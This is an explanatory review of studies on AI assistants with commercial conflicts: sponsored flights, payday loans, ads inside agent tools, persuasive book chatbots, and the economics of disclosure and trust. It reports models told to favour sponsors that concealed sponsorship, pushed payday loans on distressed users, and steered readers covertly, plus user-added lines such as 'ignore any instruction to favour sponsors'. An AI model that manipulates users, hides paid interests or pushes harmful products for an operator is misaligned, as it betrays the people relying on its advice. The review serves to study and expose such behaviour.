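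Claude's results show why it helps to separate benevolence from integrity. Claude was the model least likely to push the sponsored flight on the customer, and it never oversold that flight. But when it did mention the flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsor. Whether a customer would think well of Claude therefore depends on whether they care more about its recommendations or about disclosure.

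These concealment figures depend heavily on the judge. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 answers from other models to three different judges. One found concealed sponsorship in 5 percent of them, and the other two in 33 and 34 percent. The judges agreed much better on whether an answer mentioned the sponsored flight at all. The exact concealment rates are therefore less certain than the finding that models often mention the sponsor's product.

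### Homework help and payday loans

The third experiment uses a milder system prompt, which tells the model to promote certain companies when it believes this is "necessary for the user's benefit". In one version, the companies sell study help and the user asks for the answer to a maths problem that the model can solve itself. Every model tried to solve the problem instead of just sending the user to a sponsor. But Grok 4.1 Fast also recommended a study service in 47 percent of its answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25 percent. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini never did.

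In the other version, the companies are payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans to people who are short of money. The user might be unable to pay rent or buy insulin for a younger brother, or might have just gambled away his savings. Nine of the ten models suggested the lenders in more than 60 percent of their answers, and some did so every time. The tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so in at most 1 percent.

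This is the most worrying result because the models could have left out the lenders when a payday loan would hurt the user and still followed their instructions exactly. Claude's near-zero rate shows that a model can do this. Someone who needs insulin today may sometimes have no better source of cash, but that hardly justifies recommending a payday loan to a person who has just gambled away everything he had.

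The experiment also shows that an assistant's behaviour in one kind of conflict reveals little about its behaviour in another. GPT-5.1 never advertised a homework service to someone who didn't need it, but it readily suggested an expensive loan to someone in trouble. A tester who had tried only the maths problems would have concluded that it put users' interests first.

### Asking for a comparison table

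Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments in May 2026 with ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran 100 trials per model in each experiment. On average, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time. The lowest rate was 17 percent, for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, and the highest was 81 percent, for Qwen3.5-9B.

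The rate was harder to measure reliably than expected. The first attempt limited the judge's output to 64 tokens (words or fragments of words). One judge used all 64 on its reasoning and returned no verdict, and the measured rate came out at 4.7 percent. Even with this fixed, three judges scoring the same answers put the rate at 47, 65 and 71 percent. The 46.9 percent figure comes from the strictest judge, so it may be too low.

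They then tested what users can do for themselves by adding one of four short requests to the customer's message and leaving everything else unchanged.

| Request added by the customer | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Drop the booking-site role and act as my independent adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% |
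| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

With the last request, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o made no sponsored recommendations in 200 trials. The customer's request had more effect than a change to the site's system prompt. When Maier and colleagues changed GPT-4o's system prompt to favour the customer, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell only from 45 to 26 percent.

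The table probably contributes less than the paper's title suggests. The successful request also tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked almost as well without a table. A customer who gives this rule has in effect made the decision herself and left the assistant to carry it out. That works well for two similar flights, but it helps less with choosing a mortgage or a treatment, where the user may not know which rule to give. Asking for the table alone would show how much the comparison contributes, but none of the four requests did that.

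The request is still valuable to the traveller. In the worked example, 20 of her 100 bookings are conflict cases, and the assistant gets 72 of the other 80 right. If it picks the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of the conflict cases, she gets the better flight about 83 times out of 100. If the request cuts that rate to 1 percent, she gets it about 92 times. That is more than the 86 she got by following the assistant only outside conflict cases, and she no longer has to work out which bookings those are. The calculation assumes that the cheapest acceptable flight is the best one for her.

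It also assumes that the assistant lists the cheapest flight. The prompt in the experiment included both flights, so the model couldn't leave one out before making the table. A real booking site decides which fares its assistant can see. If the site withheld the 140-euro flight to Zurich, the traveller would get a neutral table without it.

Maier and colleagues tried the request only on flights, so it may not stop models from promoting harmful products. In their version of the payday loan test, the ten open models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 answers, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. They counted an answer as promotion if it named one of the lenders or used phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans could have counted too. They checked 30 answers by hand and estimated that the overcount was below 2 percent, but 30 answers are too few to support that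 estimate. Even if all 30 were classified correctly, the error rate could be almost 10 percent. The true rate of promotion is probably still very high.

A person with rent due in three days would also struggle to compare offers. Maier and colleagues conclude that the only protection for such users is how the developer has trained the model.

### From experiments to products

All these results describe models told to favour a sponsor. They show that many widely used models will act against a customer's interests after a mild request, and that the customer may not find out. They don't show that any company makes such a request. The setting is realistic, since Booking.com, Expedia and Trip.com all announced AI travel features in 2023, but rates measured under the researchers' system prompt are not estimates of what happens on those sites.

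The real rate could be lower. A booking site that wants customers to return has a reason not to sell them a flight at twice the price, and it may test its assistant more carefully than the researchers could with short prompts. But the rate could also be higher. Wu and colleagues used only prompting, whereas a vendor could train the model to favor sponsors or put its partners at the top of the list of flights the model receives. The sponsored flight was also so overpriced that there was an obvious reason not to recommend it, and that reason would be much weaker if the difference were only 10 euros.

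The experiments also involve two companies that a user might confuse. The booking site wrote the instruction and stood to gain from it. The model's developer had no stake in the ticket, but its training determined how far the model would follow the instruction. A traveller who trusts the developer still has to ask what the site has told the model, so Wu and colleagues want websites, as well as model makers, to answer for how their chatbots behave.

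### Where advertising appears

Some of the most widely used assistants now carry advertising. Google had extended ads in its AI search summaries to eleven more countries by December 2025, according to Maier and colleagues, who also cite reports that ChatGPT's advertising reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks of launching in January 2026. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) lists 173 advertising networks that serve AI assistants and agents, including Microsoft's network for Copilot. Of these, 107 place ads only in chat apps and similar programs.

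When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also said it would not sell users' data to advertisers or optimise ChatGPT for time spent. The next month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising, including product placements in its answers.

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (Lurie et al., 2026) provides some independent evidence about the first of these promises. Pouryousef and colleagues cite this audit as finding that ChatGPT shows its advertisements below the response, separate from the generated text. They know of no other audit of advertising in a chatbot that the public uses.

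Outsiders can easily check where an advertisement is placed, but not whether the answer is independent of it. An answer could favour an advertiser even if the advertisement sat in its own box below. To test for this, a researcher could ask ChatGPT the same hotel questions before and after one hotel chain starts advertising, and compare the change in that chain's share of recommendations with the change for chains that don't advertise. If the first chain's share rose and the others' didn't, the promise of independence would be in doubt.

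Separate advertisements avoid the arrangement in Wu and colleagues' experiments, in which the model itself has to sell, but they leave a weaker conflict. A vendor that charges for advertising earns more when people send more messages or ask more about things that advertisers sell. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent addresses the incentive to increase messages, but outsiders cannot easily verify that the company keeps it.

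The stakes are higher in medicine. OpenEvidence, an assistant that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, is free to verified health professionals in the United States and earns money from advertising, much of it for drugs. Its business resembles Practice Fusion's early one, but that isn't evidence that OpenEvidence has done anything like what Practice Fusion did. Advertisements could affect the model if it can read them, as the models in Omar and colleagues' drug experiment could. An advertisement that only the clinician sees can't affect the model in this way, but it may still affect the clinician.

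### Does ChatGPT favour buyers?

If the largest vendors keep advertising out of their answers, their assistants may serve buyers better than the experiments suggest. Tannenbaum (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* that they do, and describes general assistants as advisers aligned with the buyer, unlike sales agents that work for a merchant.

His main evidence comes from counting words and phrases in 279 conversations, selected from a large collection, in which someone seemed to be asking a GPT model what to buy. The first reply recommended something in 63 of them and contained a qualification, such as "it depends", in 109. No first reply contained phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo", either in these conversations or in a stricter selection of 56.

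More recent answers from GPT-5.4 look similar. Tannenbaum examined answers to 383 different prompts about purchases. None of the answers to the 221 prompts that asked for a recommendation contained phrases urging a transaction. Such phrases appeared in about 10 percent of the answers to the 42 prompts in which the user had already mentioned buying or booking.

This shows that ChatGPT seldom talks like a salesperson closing a sale, but not whose interests its recommendations serve. A model that told the traveller to take the 210-euro flight, without offering to book it, would count as an adviser under this method. So would many of the assistants in Wu and colleagues' first experiment, since they only had to suggest a flight. The 279 conversations also date from April 2023 to July 2025, before ChatGPT carried any advertising.

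Tannenbaum has an interest in the conclusion too. His company, Aiso, has commercial ties to Javo, an AI sales agent, and he argues that merchants need specialised agents because general assistants don't sell. He discloses the connection and is careful about what his counts can establish, but a claim that ChatGPT is on the buyer's side also gives merchants a reason to pay for an alternative.

The most informative part of his paper is a very small experiment. He gave GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, five shopping problems with invented products, once in the role of a general assistant and once in the role of a responsible sales representative. It clearly chose the right product in three of the five cases in both roles. As a sales representative, it proposed a next step in all five cases, compared with two as a general assistant. It also offered to do things it could not do, such as shipping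 a cable or holding a venue, in four cases as a sales representative and two as a general assistant.

In one case, the buyer needed an office and feared outgrowing it after six months. The sales version recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower. The general version couldn't decide, but it didn't press her to sign. With only five cases and one answer for each, this illustrates how a sales role can go wrong but doesn't establish how often it does.

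### Advertising inside agents' tools

The commercial interests of companies other than the vendor can also influence an assistant. AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, often use outside services to search, compare prices or book. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a program to offer its tools to a model. When the agent calls a tool, the result becomes part of the text the model reads. If the operator of a flight search tool adds paid listings to its results, a traveller's agent may recommend one even though the agent's vendor earns nothing.

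Pouryousef and colleagues measured how common this is. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 MCP addresses, of which 101,363 responded and listed their tools. They sent harmless queries to tools that only retrieve information and searched the replies for advertising. They found some evidence of it at 579 of the addresses that responded (0.57 percent), and advertisements appeared in the results from 226 of these. Advertising was rarer in software packages that users install on their own computers, where they found it in 52 out of 122,656.

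These shares count every service equally, however much people use it. One popular shopping tool could reach more people than a thousand obscure ones, and the researchers didn't measure how often people use each. They also couldn't examine the 159,724 addresses that required a login. The figures show that few public tools carried advertising, but a traveller whose agent shops for her may see ads much more often than one time in 200.

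When advertisements appeared, the agent usually got little warning. Pouryousef and colleagues checked 6,499 advertisements for five kinds of information that European rules and American guidance call for.

| Information given with the advertisement | Share of advertisements |
|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| Commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
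| Reason for showing it | 5.5% |

In 42.2 percent of cases, the agent got none of the five. Nearly two thirds of the links also hid where they led, mostly behind a redirect on the tool operator's own site. Ordinary ad blocking wouldn't help much, because a standard list of advertising addresses matched only 4.5 percent of the links.

Many of these advertisements are affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if the user buys. An affiliate link doesn't necessarily create a conflict case. If a tool finds the ten best suitcases and then adds its affiliate code to each link, the buyer gets the same list she would have gotten without the codes. She is worse off only if the commission affects which suitcases appear or their order. The links alone don't show whether it does, so the number of advertisements doesn't measure how many recommendations are bad.

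The choice of advertisements responds to the user. Pouryousef and colleagues measured the overlap between the advertisements in two responses as the number in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.94 when they repeated a query. It fell by 0.42 when they changed the topic, and by 0.40 when they kept the topic and changed only the purpose, for instance by asking to buy the item online. But the disclosures didn't adapt, so a tool that failed to label its advertisements for a general question also failed to label them for someone about to buy.

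Even when an advertisement is labelled, the user may not see the label, because the model may leave it out of its answer. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models often didn't mention a sponsorship that they had information about, but the system prompt had instructed them to favour the sponsor. An agent without that instruction might pass the label on more often.

Operators have a reason to omit the "sponsored" label. The shopping models that Allouah and colleagues tested were less likely to buy a product with that label, so an operator that disclosed sponsorship could lose sales to one that didn't. The agent's tendency to avoid sponsored products, which protects the user, also depends on whom the agent works for. Pouryousef and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wadi and Ma in which this tendency weakened when the system prompt told the agent that it was acting for a booking platform.

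Pouryousef and colleagues, one of whom works at Google, propose that MCP should carry a standard marker for each paid item, naming the advertiser, the reason for showing the item and the link's real destination. The user's app could then display the marker itself, regardless of the model's output. The scheme would depend on operators declaring their own advertisements, and those who now hide them might not. But an app could catch some undeclared advertisements by checking the same results for affiliate codes and redirects.

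## Do people notice divergent objectives and rely less?

A "sponsored" label protects users only if they notice it and change what they do. In Tang and colleagues' experiment with a chatbot that advertised, about half of the people shown a label missed it. AIhub's article on the experiment, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), suggests one reason is that people easily forget companies build chatbots to make money when they are asking for life advice or emotional support.

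### Choosing a book with a chatbot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, which they expected to receive. The researchers secretly treated a random fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and someone choosing without influence would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

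The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their predictions and analysis plans in advance. In January 2026, participants used one of three systems: a search page with sponsored books at the top, a chatbot that showed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally, or a chatbot instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. In February, the researchers tested two variants of the persuading chatbot. One group was warned that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. The other group used a chatbot instructed to hide its persuasion. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ significantly between them.

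| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Kept the book when offered $1 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| Persuading chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% |
| Persuading chatbot, told to hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% |

Using the neutral chatbot instead of the search page made little difference, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people had a large effect. If 20 percent of people would have picked a sponsored book anyway, the persuading chatbot changed the minds of about half of the other 80 percent.

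The chatbot seldom lied to promote sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues found demonstrably false praise only 3 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common for sponsored books, and remarks linking the book to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common. The chatbot also added caveats to the other books or described them in a few flat words. Conversations in which it did this more were the most likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

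The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This result doesn't rule out that labels help, because the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, and the two groups took part a few weeks apart. But even a 15-point fall would have left 46 percent of people choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the rate expected by chance.

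Fewer than a quarter of participants who used the unlabelled persuading chatbot reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about its direction, since 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored. With the warning and labels, still only 40 percent reported bias. This figure doesn't show how many people missed the labels, because participants were asked about bias, and someone who saw the labels might reasonably have thought the chatbot was being open with her. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments.

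The chatbot that hid its persuasion was less effective, but participants reported bias about as rarely as with the search page. A vendor worried about being caught might accept the lower sales.

### Were the readers worse off?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The groups didn't differ significantly in the share who kept the book or in their confidence that it was a good fit. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuading chatbot had created real conviction, because people would have given up a book they didn't want.

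This is weak evidence about whether the chatbot harmed participants. The books cost $7.40 on average, and nearly two thirds of participants gave theirs up for a dollar, so most can't have cared much which book they got. The rest showed only that they valued their book at more than a dollar. If the chatbot steered someone from a book she valued at $6 to one she valued at $3, she would have kept either. Participants also decided before reading any of the book, soon after the chatbot had praised it, so their answers partly measure how persuasive the chatbot was.

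The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. Of the 404 people who had used the unlabelled persuading chatbot, 26 switched from the book to the dollar and five switched the other way. Those 26 were about one in six of the people who had kept the book, compared with about one in 13 in the search group. They may have concluded that the book was worse than they had thought, or they may have resented the manipulation, and the study can't show which. The drop was just as large in the group that had seen labels throughout, so people apparently learned something from the researchers' explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

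Some readers probably lost out, because they would otherwise have chosen a book they liked better. But the loss was probably small, because every book on the screen matched the reader's request and sponsored books cost no more than the others. Participants had also agreed not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas real shoppers can look them up.

Other experiments measure harm more directly. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, and the others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive items. All three AI groups spent more than the search group. The group with the steering version spent over a euro more on average, but the clothes they bought had no better Amazon ratings. Ratings are a rough guide to quality, but paying more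 for a similar T-shirt is a clearer loss than picking a different novel.

People with AI help in that experiment spent more even though they reported lower trust than those who searched for themselves. The unmodified ChatGPT and Gemini had no instruction to sell. Zac and Gal attribute part of the extra spending to chatbots' tendency to recommend established brands.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds. One was strictly better, so the choice was not a matter of taste. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved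 people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

These figures give a rough break-even point. If the chatbot promotes the better fund with probability p, using it as these participants did helps on average only if 20p is greater than 30(1 − p), which means p must be above 60 percent. An investor who thinks the bank's chatbot is equally likely to promote either fund would do better without it.

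### Disclosure between people

Before chatbots existed, psychologists found that disclosing a conflict of interest may not help the listener. The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). An estimator guesses the value of a jar of coins and earns more for an accurate guess. An adviser has better information about the jar but may earn more when the estimator guesses too high. The experiment compared estimators who knew about the adviser's incentive with those who didn't.

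Estimators who knew about the conflict still didn't discount the advice enough, and advisers gave more biased advice when the estimator knew. Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the added bias. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice can exaggerate to make up for it. She may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the listener has been warned.

Together these effects can leave a listener worse off with disclosure than without it. Suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24 and the estimator, who is slightly suspicious, guesses $23. With disclosure, the adviser says $28 and the estimator takes off $3 and guesses $25. His guess is now $5 too high instead of $3, even though he is more sceptical. Disclosure helps him only if it increases his discount by more than it increases the adviser's exaggeration.

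Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, explains why listeners discount advice too little. To discount it correctly, a listener would have to know how honest the adviser is, how tempting she finds the money and how temptation affects advice. Most people think of a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption, so they underestimate how much it can distort an honest adviser's advice. Patients readily accept that doctors in general can be influenced, but few can imagine that their own doctor could be. Disclosing a conflict can even increase trust, because it makes the adviser seem candid.

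People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In one experiment that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses moved towards that year, even though they knew it had nothing to do with Attila. If an assistant tells the traveller that a fair price for her flight is 210 euros, the figure may influence her in the same way, even after she learns about the commission.

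Later research partly supports this account. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), the same researchers ran further experiments on exaggeration and moral licensing, and again concluded that disclosure can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They also warn that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, but add that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

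Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed. Some experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms soften the harmful effects. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure tends to succeed in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the reply applies well to chatbots. The chatbots in the book experiment rarely said anything false, so their readers had no obvious lie to catch. Feedback is also weak when users never see the options the assistant left out.

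Only part of the coin-jar result carries over to the book experiment. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbot used almost the same tactics with labels as without them, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Unlike the advisers, it didn't push harder to make up for the labels. The readers, much like the estimators, made little or no allowance for them. But if labels reduced a vendor's sales, the vendor could still compensate as the advisers did, by adjusting the assistant's instructions until sales recovered.

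### How people judge an assistant's motives

People may discount an assistant's advice too little because they start by assuming that the assistant shares their objectives. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested this with economic choices that have no single right answer, such as whether to take a smaller payment now or a larger one later. Participants made each choice themselves, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their prediction was close.

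In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to predict that it would choose as they personally had. Those with more experience of AI didn't make more accurate predictions. He and colleagues describe a person's prediction as

ρ × (her own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (the average person's choice) + r × b

Here b is the gap between the AI's choice and the average person's. Someone with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. A person with a higher ρ projects more of her own preferences onto the AI, and a person with a lower r overlooks more of the gap.

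Suppose the traveller would pay 40 euros extra for a flexible ticket and the average person would pay 30, but the assistant acts as if it were worth 70. If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.25, she expects the assistant to value it at 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 40, or 45 euros. She thinks its valuation differs from hers by 5 euros when the actual difference is 30, so she may hand over a decision she should have kept.

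In this model, a better-aligned assistant can leave such a user worse off. Suppose her loss from delegating is the square of the gap between the assistant's choice and her own, and her loss from deciding for herself is 30. She perceives only half of any gap. If the gap is 14, she perceives 7, expects a loss of 49 from delegating and decides for herself. If the vendor then narrows the gap to 10, she perceives 5, expects a loss of 25 and delegates, so her actual loss rises from 30 to 100.

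Nobody stood to gain from GPT-4o's choices in this experiment, and newer models may make choices closer to what people expect. He et al. think people's habit of projecting their own preferences onto AI will last longer than the mismatch with GPT-4o, because people with different preferences can't all be right about the same system. They found that people project onto other people to a similar extent.

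*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that giving an AI assistant more functions, or having it briefly explain its output, did not reliably change how intelligent or trustworthy people thought it was. This bears on whether people assume that a capable assistant also means well. The study showed 270 American Reddit users a page with a built-in assistant. For some, it only summarised the post, and for others it also tagged topics and checked facts. Participants noticed the additional functions.

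However, people who thought the assistant was more intelligent also rated its ability, integrity and benevolence higher. Those who saw it as more like a person rated its benevolence in particular higher. The researchers measured these opinions at the same time, so a generally favourable attitude to AI could explain all of them. The experiment suggests that users who think an assistant is competent also tend to think well of its motives, but it gives no good evidence that a vendor can make an assistant seem kinder by adding features.

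In *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, Choung, David and Ross (2022) examined whether users distinguish between a technology's competence, benevolence and integrity. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans about smart technologies and used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. The questions formed two groups, one about how well the technology works and the other about its human-like qualities, such as the values behind its design. People therefore seem to distinguish competence from character, but not to divide character into benevolence and integrity. Opinions about how well the technology works had the larger overall effect on whether people intended to use it.

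The survey predates ChatGPT, and the number of groups depends partly on which questions the researchers ask. But if users of chat assistants think like the survey's respondents, many will misread an assistant that has only one of the two qualities. For example, they would see an assistant that discloses its sponsor as generally well-intentioned, even while it recommends the more expensive flight.

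People pay attention to an adviser's reasons as well as its conclusions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports an experiment in which 121 people compared three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The researchers first measured each participant's values. The first adviser recommended the option those values favoured and argued from the same values, the second recommended that option for other reasons, and the third argued from the participant's values for the opposite option. Participants chose the third as the adviser they would most like to ask 40 percent of the time, and the first 31 percent of the time.

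This suggests that people want more than agreement from advice, but an adviser with a stake in the choice can exploit that by tailoring its stated reasons to the listener. The persuading chatbots did this when they linked sponsored books to readers' tastes, and conversations with more of this tailoring were more likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book.

Participants became more careful as the adviser's role grew. In new tasks, they declined to use any of the advisers 12 percent of the time for a consultation, 27 percent for drafting a message and 38 percent for acting on their behalf. The preference for the adviser that shared only their reasons also disappeared. The tasks were hypothetical and none of the advisers had anything to sell, so the results show caution about giving up control, not suspicion of a motive.

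### Is it a mistake to keep relying?

Someone who follows an assistant without noticing that it is steering them may still have reasoned well. The persuading chatbot praised one book and was lukewarm about the rest, and an honest bookseller who thought that book was the best would have done the same. The 61.2 percent in Salvi and colleagues' unlabelled group therefore isn't evidence of irrationality. The extra spending in Zac and Gal's experiment isn't either, because shoppers may have chosen sensibly among the more expensive brands that the chatbot showed them.

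The results of He and colleagues weaken this defence. A user who knows nothing about an assistant's aims should be uncertain about them, but participants consistently erred towards expecting the assistant to be like them, even though they could earn money by being accurate. So a user's reliance can be reasonable given her beliefs even when those beliefs are too favourable to the assistant.

Users who have been told about a conflict and don't adjust are harder to defend, but even then following the advice can make sense. Suppose a reader sees five books, each equally likely to be the best one for her, and one has a "Sponsored" label. When sponsorship plays no part, the chatbot recommends the best book 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. With probability s, it recommends the sponsored book regardless. If it recommends the sponsored book, the chance that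 this is the best one is

0.2(0.8 + 0.2s) / [0.2(0.8 + 0.2s) + 0.8(0.05 + 0.95s)]

This chance is 59 percent when s is 0.1, 30 percent when s is 0.5 and 20 percent when s is 1. When s is 0.5, each of the other books has only a 17.5 percent chance, so a reader with no other information should still take the sponsored one. Taking it is a mistake only if she would have found the best book more than 30 percent of the time by using her own taste. She can't learn s from the label, and Salvi and colleagues don't know which book was best for each reader. Their results for the labelled group therefore show that disclosure changed behaviour little, but not that readers were wrong to keep choosing sponsored books.

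The coin-jar experiment is stronger evidence of a bias because every jar has a true value. Estimators can't know exactly how much an adviser is exaggerating, so some should subtract too little and others too much. That uncertainty alone doesn't explain why they subtract too little on average. They may have brought habits from ordinary life, where an adviser who exaggerates risks losing clients or her licence. These habits would make sense with a family doctor but would mislead someone using a chatbot whose vendor faces no comparable risk.

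Greubel and colleagues' experiment is the hardest to explain away. One fund was better for everyone, so taste can't explain choosing the worse one. Participants generally had something better to go on than the chatbot's advice, since far more of them chose correctly when it wasn't promoting the worse fund. Even if they had assumed from the start that the chatbot had something to sell, and so learned nothing new from the disclosure, they should already have been discounting its advice. Had they discounted it properly, the share choosing correctly would not have fallen by almost 30 points.

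## What would justify relying on a commercial assistant?

Warnings and labels did little to protect people in the experiments, so a traveller who relies on a commercial assistant needs some other assurance that it serves her interests. That assurance could come from the vendor's incentives, the way it handles advertising, outside auditors or the law.

### Reputation

A vendor that wants the traveller's future bookings has a reason to treat her well on this one. The political scientist Russell Hardin called this *encapsulated interest* in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). He argues that we trust people when we believe it is in their interest to take our interests seriously, usually because they want the relationship to continue.

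Encapsulated interest doesn't require benevolence, so it suits dealings with companies. It also goes beyond a chance match of interests, as when the cheapest suitable flight happens to pay the commission. A vendor that has encapsulated the traveller's interest will recommend the 140-euro flight even when the other flight pays the commission, because losing her as a customer would cost more than the commission earns.

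That depends on how likely she is to find out. Suppose the vendor earns 15 euros by steering her to the 210-euro flight and expects to earn 100 euros from her future bookings. Steering pays if the chance that she finds out and leaves is below 15 percent. The chance may well be higher with a published fare, since she might see the cheaper flight on another site. But in the book experiment, only 22 percent of readers reported any bias in the unlabelled persuading chatbot, even when the researchers asked them directly.

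Discovery is least likely for what economists call *credence goods*, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) reviews the economics of these markets, where the seller often both diagnoses the problem and sells the remedy. A garage may replace a part that still worked (overtreatment), do too little (undertreatment) or charge for work it never did (overcharging). The car runs well after an unnecessary repair, so the customer has no reason to complain.

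Much of an assistant's advice is hard for the user to judge even afterwards. If an assistant sells a traveller a flexible ticket and her plans don't change, she can't tell whether the ticket was a sensible precaution or a waste of money. The vendor risks almost nothing by overselling such tickets, so wanting to keep her as a customer gives it little reason to avoid doing so.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that honest advice can survive even in these markets. If customers can verify which service they received and know how much the seller makes on each one, sellers do best by setting prices that give them the same margin on every service. They then gain nothing by recommending the wrong one. (The result also needs other assumptions, for example that customers are alike and buy the remedy from whoever made the diagnosis.)

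A travel vendor could equalise its margins by charging 8 euros per booking, whichever flight the traveller takes. A 5 percent commission wouldn't do this, because the vendor would earn 10.50 euros on the more expensive flight and 7 on the other. Even with the flat charge, the vendor would earn more by talking her into a trip she would otherwise have skipped. She also can't see the vendor's margins unless it publishes them.

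Reputation restrains a vendor better when someone collects more cases than any single user could. A journalist who compared 500 recommendations with published fares might expose steering that every traveller had missed, and a vendor that feared such a story would have a reason to avoid steering even when its customers wouldn't notice it.

### Subscriptions and limits on advertising

If a vendor charges the traveller a subscription of 10 euros a month and takes no advertising or commissions, it earns the same whichever flight she books. But it still needs her to renew, so it has a reason to please her. People in the sycophancy experiments said they were more likely to return to a chatbot that flattered them. The vendor also pays for the computing time behind each answer, so under a flat fee it saves money by searching fewer fares, which is a form of undertreatment.

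Advertising, for its part, can pay for a service that some people would not otherwise get. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a single vendor that chooses the quality, amount of advertising and price of each of its plans. Users differ in how much they value quality. If a plan has quality q and an advertising level α between 0 and 1, the user gets an effective quality of

q(1 − δα)

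Here δ is the share of the service's usefulness that full advertising destroys, for example by biasing recommendations or making users reluctant to share information. The vendor also earns more from advertising when the service is better.

With subscriptions alone, this vendor offers nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least, because a good cheap plan would tempt its higher-paying customers to downgrade. Advertising revenue can make some of those users worth serving, but it leaves people who pay to avoid ads worse off. Suppose an ad-free premium plan is worth 20 euros a month to the traveller, and a middle plan is worth 12 to her and costs 7. She would gain 5 from the middle plan, so the vendor can charge at most 15 for the premium one. If advertising lowers the middle plan's value to her to 9 and its price to 6, she would gain only 3 from it, so the vendor can raise the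 premium price to 17 and she pays 2 euros more for the same service.

A cap on advertising makes the cheaper plans more useful but cuts the revenue that helps fund their quality. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, users' total benefit compares as follows.

| Rule | Users' total benefit |
|---|---|
| No limit on advertising | 0.032 |
| Cap at 78% of the maximum | 0.049 |
| Complete ban | 0.042 |

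In the same example, some tighter caps leave users worse off than a ban would. Under these caps, most of the users who value quality least lose their useful service, while others still put up with ads.

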